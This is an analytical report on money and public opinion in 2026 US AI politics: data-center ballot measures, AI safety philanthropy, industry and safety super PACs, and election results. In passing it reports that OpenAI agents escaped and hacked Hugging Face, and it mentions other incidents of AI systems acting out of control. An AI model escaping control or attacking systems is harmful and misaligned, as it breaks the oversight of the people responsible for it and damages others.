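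The count slightly overstates how united the country is. Campaigners chose many of the places and collected the signatures, so towns with angry residents were more likely to vote. Not all the measures were bans, either. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker of that night's votes, includes zoning referendums, requirements for voter approval, and advisory questions. But the hostility isn't confined to those towns. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

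*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among the voters' main concerns.

There is no reliable national total for what each side spent on the 41 measures, because local ballot committees generally report to city, county or state offices and not to the Federal Election Commission. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports $79 million in spending by AI super PACs, but that money went to races for Congress, not to these measures. The industry is spending more in state and local politics. Public Citizen's Texas director told Bisnow that it was unlike anything the group had seen a year earlier.

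This gap limits what anyone can learn from the result. If data-center companies spent heavily on the measures, the spending failed almost everywhere. But they may have spent little because they expected to lose or planned to build elsewhere, in which case the vote doesn't show whether a large campaign would have worked.

### How they compare with AI safety donors

| Group | Money | What keeps it going | What might end its opposition |
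|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | Dues and lost pay; AI share unknown | Members who still have jobs | A contract on pay, consent and job security |
| Copyright holders | $13.3 million in 2025 for The New York Times alone | Hope of damages or licence fees | Payment |
| Local opponents | No national total; much of the work is unpaid | A planned project nearby | Cancellation, or sometimes lower bills and other concessions |
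| AI safety donors | About $432 million in 2025, of which about $10.7 million was identifiable advocacy | A few donors' wealth and interest | Evidence that AI is safe, or rules that make it so |

Philanthropy is the largest of the four by visible spending. Among the others, copyright holders can keep going longest without donations. The Times has reason to continue as long as a win might bring in much more than the suit costs, and its revenue is growing. Unions have a steadier income than almost any advocacy group, but they could lose it to the technology they are fighting. If driverless trucks replace drivers, the Teamsters will lose dues when they most need them.

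If a residents' group dissolves soon after it wins, that matters less than it would for a lobbying group, because a ban in a city charter stays in force without further funding. A developer can return with a new proposal, but in a place like Edgewater it would first have to persuade the voters.

The groups differ most in what AI companies would have to do to satisfy them. Copyright holders have mostly shown that they will accept money. Unions want lasting rules as well as money, but only for particular workplaces. A data center developer may be able to win over some residents by paying for its own power or giving up a tax break, but not those who don't want the building there at all. Payments and concessions like these would not satisfy a donor who fears that AI could kill everyone.

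Groups that want a pause in AI development should therefore be careful about counting unions, copyright holders and local opponents as permanent allies. A company could settle with its writers, license its training data and move a data center to a friendlier county without slowing its research. This would also be cheap, as Anthropic's record settlement came to about 9% of its revenue for half a year.

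Local opponents could be the exception, even though few of them aim to restrict AI research. One research group estimates that they blocked or delayed about $64 billion of data-center projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Companies can usually move a blocked project, so a single town's victory probably has almost no effect on AI. But moving gets harder as more places refuse. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity. If restrictions spread that far, people worried about their electricity bills could slow AI development more than campaigns for a pause have so far.

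## Is public opposition to AI manufactured by its funders?

Funders probably did not manufacture most of the public opposition to AI. Americans' concern about AI rose sharply in 2023 and has hardly changed since, even though the largest donor to AI safety has multiplied its giving. But critics who say that donors manufactured the concern are right that a few rich people pay for much of the organised campaign for AI safeguards, and that some of them hide their names.

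### The accusation

In November 2025 David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He said that "propaganda money" from donors in effective altruism, a movement to do the most good using evidence and reason, had reshaped the American debate (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, replied that it saw enormous potential in AI and supported nonpartisan work on managing the risks.

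Sacks drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who maps organisations concerned with extinction risk from AI. She considers them a top-down rather than grassroots movement. In 2025 she put their donors' spending at more than $1 billion. On 17 October 2026 her site, AI Panic, listed a total of $2.879 billion.

The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump policy group, gives a much larger figure. Its summary of *The $43 Billion Machine* lists $5.9 billion already given by effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic, and $37.8 billion in pledges. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, the group's president, Buzzetti, describes the pledges as part of a "fight to manipulate American public opinion".

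*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, a student publication, alleges a "premeditated effort" to win support for slowing AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face. A week after the companies disclosed the hack, 1,300 employees of AI labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter. Wang links their leaders and funders to effective altruism through past jobs, political donations and, in one case, an account on the movement's online forum.

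These ties are real, but they are weak evidence of premeditation. The letter openly credited both nonprofits. Advocates who already wanted a slowdown had reason to act quickly after an alarming incident, even if they had planned nothing beforehand. Wang also calls Anthropic the primary funder of Public First Action, although the company has supplied at most about 40% of the group's money.

### What the totals contain

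About 71% of Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion total, or roughly $2 billion, comes from Coefficient. The total combines past grants with transfers between organisations, recommendations to other donors, and commitments that Coefficient expects to make. Including transfers can double-count money, as when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) passes on money from Vitalik Buterin.

Projected commitments probably make up much of the total. Coefficient expected to commit $1 billion or more in 2026, about twice its total for the previous two years. Grantees can't yet have spent most of that on trying to persuade people.

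Much of the rest paid for research. The 2025 entries in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* include $4.1 million for Epoch AI, $775,000 for a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and $615,000 for the University of Illinois. Research can influence public debate, but funding an academic laboratory is a slow and unreliable way to sway public opinion.

About 2.5% of the money the largest AI safety donors gave in 2025 can be identified as going to advocacy. The same share of Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion total would be $72 million, and 15%, the highest guess from people in the field, would be about $430 million. If $1 billion of that total is still unpaid, the range falls to $47–282 million, spread over several years. Even the low end is enough to pay for a serious campaign, though it is less than Meta spends on federal lobbying in two years.

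Bull Moose's figures are less useful here because they include money for causes such as malaria nets, so they can't show how much anyone spent on turning people against AI. Coefficient accounts for $3.9 billion of the $5.9 billion already given, and it also funds global health and animal welfare. Its total giving since 2011 is about $7 billion, according to Smith. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* describes the funding it announced in July 2026 for GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health.

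Bull Moose also contradicts itself. Its press release says that the groups have spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", while its summary puts political giving at $611 million, about a tenth as much. The summary says that 99.8% of this giving went to Democrats, but the press release applies that percentage only to donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees.

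The group itself shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Those ties are a good reason to check the group's sums, but the sums are wrong whatever its political connections.

### When concern rose

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life. The results below come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The last column shows Coefficient's spending on technical safety, security and field-building.

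| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Coefficient's AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | $168 million |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | $351 million |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | Over $1 billion expected |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023. A change in the question's wording can't explain the jump, because the wording changed after the 2021 survey but not during those months, according to the questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2026). Coefficient's commitments then grew about sixfold, while concern stayed within two points of its August 2023 level. If this money were driving public opinion, concern should have kept rising.

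OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December 2022 survey, and millions of people tried it over the following months. In March 2023, FLI published its letter calling for a pause. An annual survey can't separate the effects of the two. But a 14-point rise means about 36 million American adults changed their answer. If safety donors had achieved that with the entire $72 million estimated above, including money they spent later, they would have paid $2 a person, an implausibly low price for changing someone's mind. It is much more likely that people reacted to the technology and to unpaid news coverage, some of it about FLI's letter.

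National concern held steady, but concern among people under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%. The rise among young adults fits the accusation somewhat better than the national figure does, because safety groups started paying online video creators during this period, whose audiences are probably younger than average. But young adults also became more pessimistic about work, with the share who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rising from 61% to 73%.

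The paid videos reached too few people to explain much of the public opposition to AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), ControlAI's own YouTube videos had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. Even if every view of those two videos came from a different American adult, they would have reached little more than 1% of adults in the country.

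Paying creators also can't have caused the rise in concern in 2023, because the campaign to do so began in earnest only in 2025. Over the previous decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on getting elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. FLI has since funded 30 projects to make videos and other online content, and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

### Other countries and other worries

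Sacks's comparison with China looks less persuasive once other countries are included. According to Pew Research Center, 50% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in spring 2025. Only Italy matched that figure (Axios, *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety*, 2025), but Australia was at 49%, Brazil at 48% and Greece at 47% (New Space Economy, *What Does the World Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The advocacy groups that AI safety donors support work mainly in the United States, Britain and Brussels.

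South Korea, at 16%, and India, at 19%, fit Sacks's theory better because they have little of this advocacy or concern. Funding might therefore explain part of the gap between the United States and South Korea, but it can't explain why Brazil is so much closer to the United States. Jobs, trust in government and experience with earlier technologies could all affect concern. People in other countries also see American news and videos, so no country is a perfect comparison. Pew interviewed people by phone in some countries and face to face in others, according to the methods section of *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which could explain small differences but hardly one of more than 30 points.

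Most people also worry about different things than the donors do. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and harm to human relationships. This was presumably not the result the foundation wanted. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. That year's election ads about data centers were mostly about tax breaks and electricity bills.

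Some of AI's fiercest critics reject the donors' main argument. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and military AI while executives get rich. McQue's (2026) NPR guide to the AI debate covers competing ideologies and figures as different as Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. A single funding network is unlikely to be behind all of them.

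Donors could still have some influence on public opposition even though their worries differ from the public's, because safety groups also campaign on popular concerns. Encode and the Secure AI Project run a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety from offices in Washington and San Francisco, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). In Utah, Encode commissioned a poll that found broad support for a bill it was backing, then used the result in mass text messages urging voters to contact their representatives. The Secure AI Project says it aims to protect children as well as prevent severe harm from advanced AI. These groups probably took up the concern about children because voters already had it, but their campaigns can still strengthen it or direct it towards a particular bill.

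A similar theory holds that China pays Americans to oppose data centers. It has spread among wealthy technology investors despite a lack of evidence, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Local campaigns cost too little to need a large foreign backer.

### What surveys can't show

National polls can't rule out that concern would have fallen after 2023 if safety groups had spent nothing. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so it doesn't measure support for a pause or a licensing law. Polls of the public also can't show whether donors influenced legislators, the main audience for much of the earlier funding. Safety groups helped bring very similar bills to Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, so donors may have had more effect on which laws politicians consider than on how worried voters are.

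Polls can also miss short bursts of attention. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts that got 173 million views. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI's importance to the public rose more in the following week than it had over the past year. Pew's latest survey, in June, was too early to measure this. The episode is the best example so far of someone close to the AI safety movement moving public attention, though the posts needed no advertising budget.

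Comparing states would give better evidence. FLI's 2026 campaign for regulation began in only five states, so a pollster who had surveyed those states and similar ones before and after the advertisements ran could estimate how many people changed their minds because of them. A randomised trial of the videos would cost even less, but it would not measure the effect of people sharing them.

### The industry's own campaign

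AI companies' allies pay for persuasion too. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, has announced a $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy. In a WIRED story quoted by Pixel Envy, Taylor Lorenz reported that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread the group's message about the threat from China. Lorenz received the offer herself, and an agency employee told her the aim was to shift public debate subtly. At $5,000 per video, $10 million would pay for 2,000 videos and FLI's $100,000 a month would pay for 20 a month, though nobody has published how many videos Build American AI bought.

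IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* calls the effort a "secret campaign". According to the newsletter Obsolete, Build American AI also paid a contractor that used AI "journalists". Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, complained to the New York Post about the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism", and the Post didn't mention who funds his own group.

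The industry also appeals to popular worries. In late 2025, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm ran advertisements urging lawmakers to protect children, jobs and intellectual property by passing AI standards that would let US companies win, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

In January 2026, Tyler Johnston of the industry watchdog the Midas Project found suspiciously similar posts from more than a dozen conservative influencers opposing the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block sales of advanced AI chips to China (Johnston 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*). The similarities suggest that someone supplied a script, but they don't show who did or whether anyone paid.

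For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts by dozens of accounts that had criticised AI safety advocates. He sorted their arguments into nine types, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", and found that each surged just after Coxon's resignation. He attributes much of the activity to accounts tied to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, a group that supports the Trump administration's AI policy.

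Johnston's evidence has the same weakness as the Stanford Review's investigation. He chose accounts because they were promoting the criticism, so his sample can't show what share of all critics had industry ties. Sincere critics would also post more after a widely reported resignation. Johnston acknowledges that some of the most active accounts had no known links to the industry, and that safety groups are well funded too. His evidence supports the narrower conclusion that industry groups and their allies helped spread the backlash.

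Pew's surveys show no more effect from the industry's efforts than from its opponents'. Leading the Future announced more than $125 million in funding, yet the share of Americans more excited than concerned about AI was 10% in 2025 and 9% in 2026. The network may care more about legislators than about public enthusiasm, but nothing in these surveys suggests that it has made the public more enthusiastic about AI.

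### Who hides their donors

AI safety groups want AI companies to be more open, but they have been less open than their main opponent, Leading the Future, about one important part of their election funding. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million in "dark money" (political money from donors not disclosed to the public) to super PACs. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action wasn't available for elections, so the money must have come from others. Leading the Future's super PAC names all of its donors.

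| Organisation | Position | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's super PAC | Against state AI rules | All donors |
| Build American AI | For a single, industry-friendly federal policy | No full donor list |
| Innovation Council Action | For the Trump administration's AI policy | No donor list |
| Public First's super PACs | For safeguards | Direct donors, but not those behind the $5.5 million |
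| Public First Action | For safeguards | Anthropic's gifts, but no full donor list |
| Secure AI Project | For state safety laws | No donor list, though Jaan Tallinn's fund publishes its grants to the group |

Leading the Future is open about its funding only to a point. Greg Brockman and his wife give in a "personal capacity", so OpenAI can say it is staying out of the elections. Perplexity can't legally spend on elections because it is a government contractor, but it gave $100,000 through a separate entity. Innovation Council Action is harder to follow. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of it spending on federal elections or giving to federal committees.

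Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who gave $500,000 directly to one of its super PACs under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common, but it keeps voters from judging whether an anonymous donor has a financial interest in the laws a candidate would support. Public First Action could fix this by naming everyone whose money it passes to a super PAC, as Leading the Future's super PAC already does for its own donors.

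### What funding shows about an argument

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that rich people's agreement that AI is dangerous isn't an argument against the danger. He is right, and the same reasoning applies to Andreessen Horowitz's case against state laws. Funding can also come after the belief it supports. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, when Facebook was a year old and Dustin Moskovitz had not yet made his fortune.

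Funding affects how much a message's popularity should count as evidence. If a donor would pay for a video about AI risk whether or not the risk was real, the video's existence isn't evidence either way. Viewers can still check the video if it describes an experiment. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, changed "blackmail" to "murder" in the title of a video about an Anthropic experiment, and it went on to get 10 million views. Anyone can read Anthropic's paper and decide whether the new title was fair.

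Funding matters more where outsiders can't check what a group left out. A group that commissions a poll chooses the questions and can usually withhold results it dislikes, so Encode's poll in Utah is weaker evidence of public support than a Pew survey would be. The same would be true of Build American AI's polls.

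## What did each side spend on the 2026 US elections, and what did it get?

Super PACs that focus on AI spent between $72 million and $79 million on the 2026 races for Congress, and groups that want safeguards spent more than half of that. The industry's largest network, Leading the Future, lost all three competitive general-election races it chose. Its main rival, Public First, spent the most on a New York candidate who lost his primary, and most of the Republicans it backed lost in November. But 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, and a candidate's party predicts these results better than AI spending does.

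### The crypto model

The cryptocurrency industry showed in 2024 how a single industry could use a super PAC. Its committee, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars punishing candidates who wanted stricter rules and helping friendly ones in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year, Fairshake said he was leaving "thanks to our efforts" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). A senator in another state might then avoid criticising crypto even if Fairshake spent nothing there, so the threat of spending can influence far more politicians than the advertising budget could reach.

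Leading the Future's backers copied this plan when they launched the network in August 2025 with about $100 million. The network shares a strategist with Fairshake and has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission, according to journalist Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed. The two arms can appeal to opposite loyalties. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that the network told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams "fought back against MAGA", and voters in Texas that the Republican Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior".

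Meta's own committees had spent very little by June. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unofficial tracker, lists $1.9 million in spending by two that work on state races in Texas and Illinois. Two others held $45 million and $20 million but were dormant.

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Anthropic's gifts can't pay for election work, so the group's three super PACs, one for each party and one that supports both, rely on other donors.

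Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, concentrate on defeating candidates. They want candidates to fear being associated with the AI industry's money, whereas Public First wants both parties to support safety rules. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance gets money from tech workers and from unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together's leaders include Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign.

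Some individual donors on this side made their money in crypto. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, funds You Can Push Back, a super PAC that supports AI regulation. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund, told Curi (*AI safety money floods into political races*, 2026) that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He said he didn't want AI companies to gain the hold over candidates that crypto companies had gained in 2024.

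### What each network raised and spent

The figures below come from different dates, and some include nonprofits while others cover only super PACs. They show the rough size of each network but don't allow an exact ranking.

| Network | Raised | Spent on races | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.8 million in its super PACs by 9 July | $28.4 million by mid-October | Just over $20 million after the election |
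| Public First | $9.2 million in its super PACs by 9 July; over $80 million in its nonprofit by the end of June | $20.8 million by 9 July | Unknown |
| Guardrails Alliance | $11.7 million by mid-October, including its nonprofit | At least $1.2 million by mid-October | Unknown |
| Tomorrow Together | Unknown | $4 million announced by mid-October | Unknown |
| Meta's committees | At least $65 million by June | $1.9 million by June | $65 million in dormant committees in June |

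The tracker at Citation Needed understates what Public First's super PACs raised, so they appear to have spent more than twice their income. It probably leaves out transfers within a network to avoid counting money twice, and much of Public First's money comes from its own nonprofit. The tracker also shows Public First with nothing left in July, but only because it subtracts spending from that incomplete income figure.

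The reports about Leading the Future's funding are harder to reconcile. The network announced $125 million in early 2026 and later more than $140 million. The FEC recorded only $50.3 million in receipts for its main committee in 2025, enough to rank it sixth on the agency's list, just ahead of Elon Musk's America PAC. According to the news site NOTUS, the $125 million also covered affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. It probably also included money promised but not yet received, since the network's three super PACs together had received only $75.8 million by July 2026.

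Almost all of that $75.8 million came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together. At least $64 million of the announced money doesn't appear in the super PACs' receipts up to July. Some of it presumably went to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, and some may have been pledged but never paid.

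The super PACs received $75.8 million and spent $28.4 million on races, which would leave about $47 million. But Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, put the network's cash at just over $20 million in mid-October, while The Intercept's analysis of federal filings put it at $34 million. Depending on which figure is right, the network spent roughly $13 million to $27 million on other things. These could include salaries, consultants, polling, grants to nonprofits and advertisements about policy, because the spending totals for races count only messages for or against candidates.

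The same analysis found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks the FEC's disclosure rules. If a committee pays a new company and the company pays for the advertisements, the public may see only the first payment. The $30 million probably overlaps with the $28.4 million, so adding the two would count some advertisements twice.

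Final totals for all AI groups also differ. White's tracker shows $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, as Stan reported. Gage cites a tracker from the publication Transformer, which shows $72.3 million up to 6 November, with $27.9 million from the industry side and $44.4 million from the safety side. The industry figure looks too low, because Transformer's own writers had reported more than that for Leading the Future alone three weeks earlier. The network had spent $24.7 million by 9 July and then about $10 million on the general election, almost $35 million in total. Replacing the industry figure with that number closes nearly all of the gap between the two trackers.

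On either count, the side that wants safeguards spent about 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as its opponents, though it is outspent in lobbying. But AI companies and investors held more in reserve. Leading the Future's remaining cash and the money in Meta's dormant committees came to about $85 million, more than both sides combined spent on races for Congress.

### The fight over Alex Bores

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York bill to regulate advanced AI. Almost all of the network's attack spending through July targeted Bores, and he accounted for 29% of its total spending on races through mid-October.

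Public First spent more to help Bores, though press totals differ. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, which adds up to more than $23 million. Sledge gives a combined total of $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all primaries. That would put Public First's share at about $13 million.

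The lower figure is more likely. By 9 July, two weeks after the vote, White's tracker showed that Public First had spent a total of $15.6 million supporting Democrats. If $15 million of that had gone to Bores, only $0.6 million would have been left for the other Democrats it backed. The higher figure may include spending by allied groups such as Dream NYC, whose donors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

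Leading the Future spent about $8 million to keep Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, out of Congress. He finished second to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, who had also campaigned on AI safety and in the autumn endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Spending like this can still work if it frightens other politicians. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it may attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising, but also that a rival network may spend even more in reply. Crypto's critics could not count on such support in 2024. Bores, who had reason to find some good in his loss, argued to The Intercept that the money had made AI a more prominent issue. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) similarly concluded the day after the primary that the results had not silenced candidates who wanted AI regulation.

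It is hard to tell whether the advertisements made Bores lose the primary, because we can't see how people would have voted without the AI money. His supporters outspent Leading the Future by about three to two, so he would have won if the larger budget decided the race. But attack advertising may work better than praise, and voters may have preferred Lasher.

### How the industry's side lost its donors

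Leading the Future's main committee had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $10 million to each of its two party arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It received no new donations from July to September. Building the Future, a second committee on the same side that supports data centers, also reported none.

The largest loss came from inside OpenAI, where employees objected to Brockman's plan to give a second $25 million, a third as much as the network's super PACs had received in total. By the end of September he had withdrawn the gift. Brockman gave in his own name, but staff had some reason to see Leading the Future as the company's project because Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, had helped found it. Hashim and Irwin think both men underestimated how angry employees would be. They also say reporting by their own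 publication, Transformer, helped cause the backlash.

In October, Jay Carney, who works for the technology investor Ron Conway, said that Conway also regretted his early donation to the network. Conway is a major Democratic donor. Hashim and Irwin argue that Leading the Future repeated one of Fairshake's mistakes by recruiting donors from both parties and then making partisan moves that drove some of them away. They also think that recent incidents in which AI systems acted out of control made the group's main demand, overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard, impossible to sell to voters.

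Money on the AI safety side was growing. On 14 October Curi reported that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates in both parties. That total includes Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million, and personal donations from AI researchers such as Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI. Comparing it with Leading the Future's $28.4 million is a little unfair because the latter covers only the network's own spending on races, but the safety side was also ahead on narrower counts.

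The threat of heavy spending had worked for crypto, but it seems to have backfired for the AI industry. Several donors told Curi that they gave mainly because they feared industry money would silence candidates. A huge campaign fund can scare politicians, but it also gives opponents a reason to raise money, and many of these opponents were well-paid people who worked in AI.

In October, Guardrails Alliance targeted industry-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts, as Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. Some Democrats complained that opposing Democratic candidates could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California Democrat who has long worked on AI safety.

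Leading the Future mostly avoided close races. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, and Sledge found that only 5% of all direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. The network even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Its spokespeople said that AI legislation would need 60 votes in the Senate and that anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition.

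That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He spoke before the vote and soon after his staff's revolt, so he may have been trying to calm his employees as well as judging the evidence.

### The results in November

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that super PACs favouring rapid AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. The table shows some of the main races, with most of the sums taken from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

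| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $3.2 million to $4.8 million from Leading the Future's network for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 from Leading the Future's network for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
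| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican); $977,000 from Larsen's group for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |
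| Maine Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Michigan Senate | About $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |

The industry spent more on South Carolina than on any other close general-election race, backing Graham against the Democrat, Annie Andrews. Published totals for that spending range from $3.2 million in federal records to $4.8 million in press reports. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" during the campaign. Graham lost on the same day that voters elsewhere rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot measure. Alliance for a Better Future, a separate conservative group that supports AI development, spent in Maine and Michigan.

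The Democrats Public First backed won, including Wiener and Rutinel, but most of its Republicans lost. One of them, Scott Singer, lost in Florida's 25th District to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. That was a direct victory for the industry over the safety network. Leading the Future's other wins came in safe seats.

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance had the best record. In the general election, Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five, and all of them lost. The often repeated figure of 11 out of 11 includes Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him. The two groups opposed ten different candidates, nine of them Republicans.

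Both main networks plan to continue. Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might," and Leading the Future promised a "multi-cycle effort" lasting to 2028.

### Why wins and losses prove little

A super PAC can achieve a high win rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing causes. More than $64 million of crypto money went into the Ohio race, where Brown beat Husted and returned to the Senate.

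Counting races also overstates how successful the spending was. According to White's *Election results*, crypto and AI groups had spent in the primaries for 88 of the seats White tracked on election night, and they got the result they wanted in 80 (91%). But only 72% of their money had gone to the winning side, because they spent more on some of the races they lost.

The national swing toward Democrats is an even bigger problem. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) measured the share of each group's general-election money that backed winners. It was 100% for WinSenate, which supports Democrats, and 91% for the Democrats' main House committee, compared with 3% and 4% for their Republican counterparts. Differences in the quality of their advertisements can't explain a gap that large. A group was likely to finish 2026 with a good record if it mostly opposed Republicans, and a bad one if it mostly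 supported them in close races.

The perfect record of the two newer groups is therefore weaker evidence of their influence than it seems, because Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night. If each of the ten targets already had a 90% chance of losing, all ten would lose about 35% of the time, and more often if the races tended to go the same way. If the races had been independent coin tosses, the chance would have been about one in a thousand. Democratic gains can't explain why Jimmy Gomez, the only Democrat on the list, lost his Los Angeles seat, but many other things could have decided a single race.

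Flint lost the general election in a Montana district that Fox News had described as reliably Republican in April, when Leading the Future pledged to help him and two others through their primaries. Guardrails Alliance opposed him, but it would be premature to credit the group with his defeat without checking how many other Republicans lost similar districts.

AI groups were also minor spenders in most of these campaigns. Their $79 million was 2% of the about $4 billion that outside groups spent on the races, including primaries, that PaidForPolitics had scored by mid-November. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%, but this doesn't show that money caused the wins, because donors prefer candidates who are already likely to win.

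The issue may have mattered more than the advertisements. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, though people may call a subject important when an interviewer names it. A candidate who attacked data centers could benefit from this concern with or without a super PAC's help.

A better test would compare the swing in each race with the swing in similar districts where AI groups spent nothing, but it would be unreliable with so few races. Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races. If swings in similar districts differ by about four percentage points for unrelated reasons, those differences would still average about 2.3 points across three races, enough to hide a two-point effect from AI money.

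## Does the side with more money get the laws it wants?

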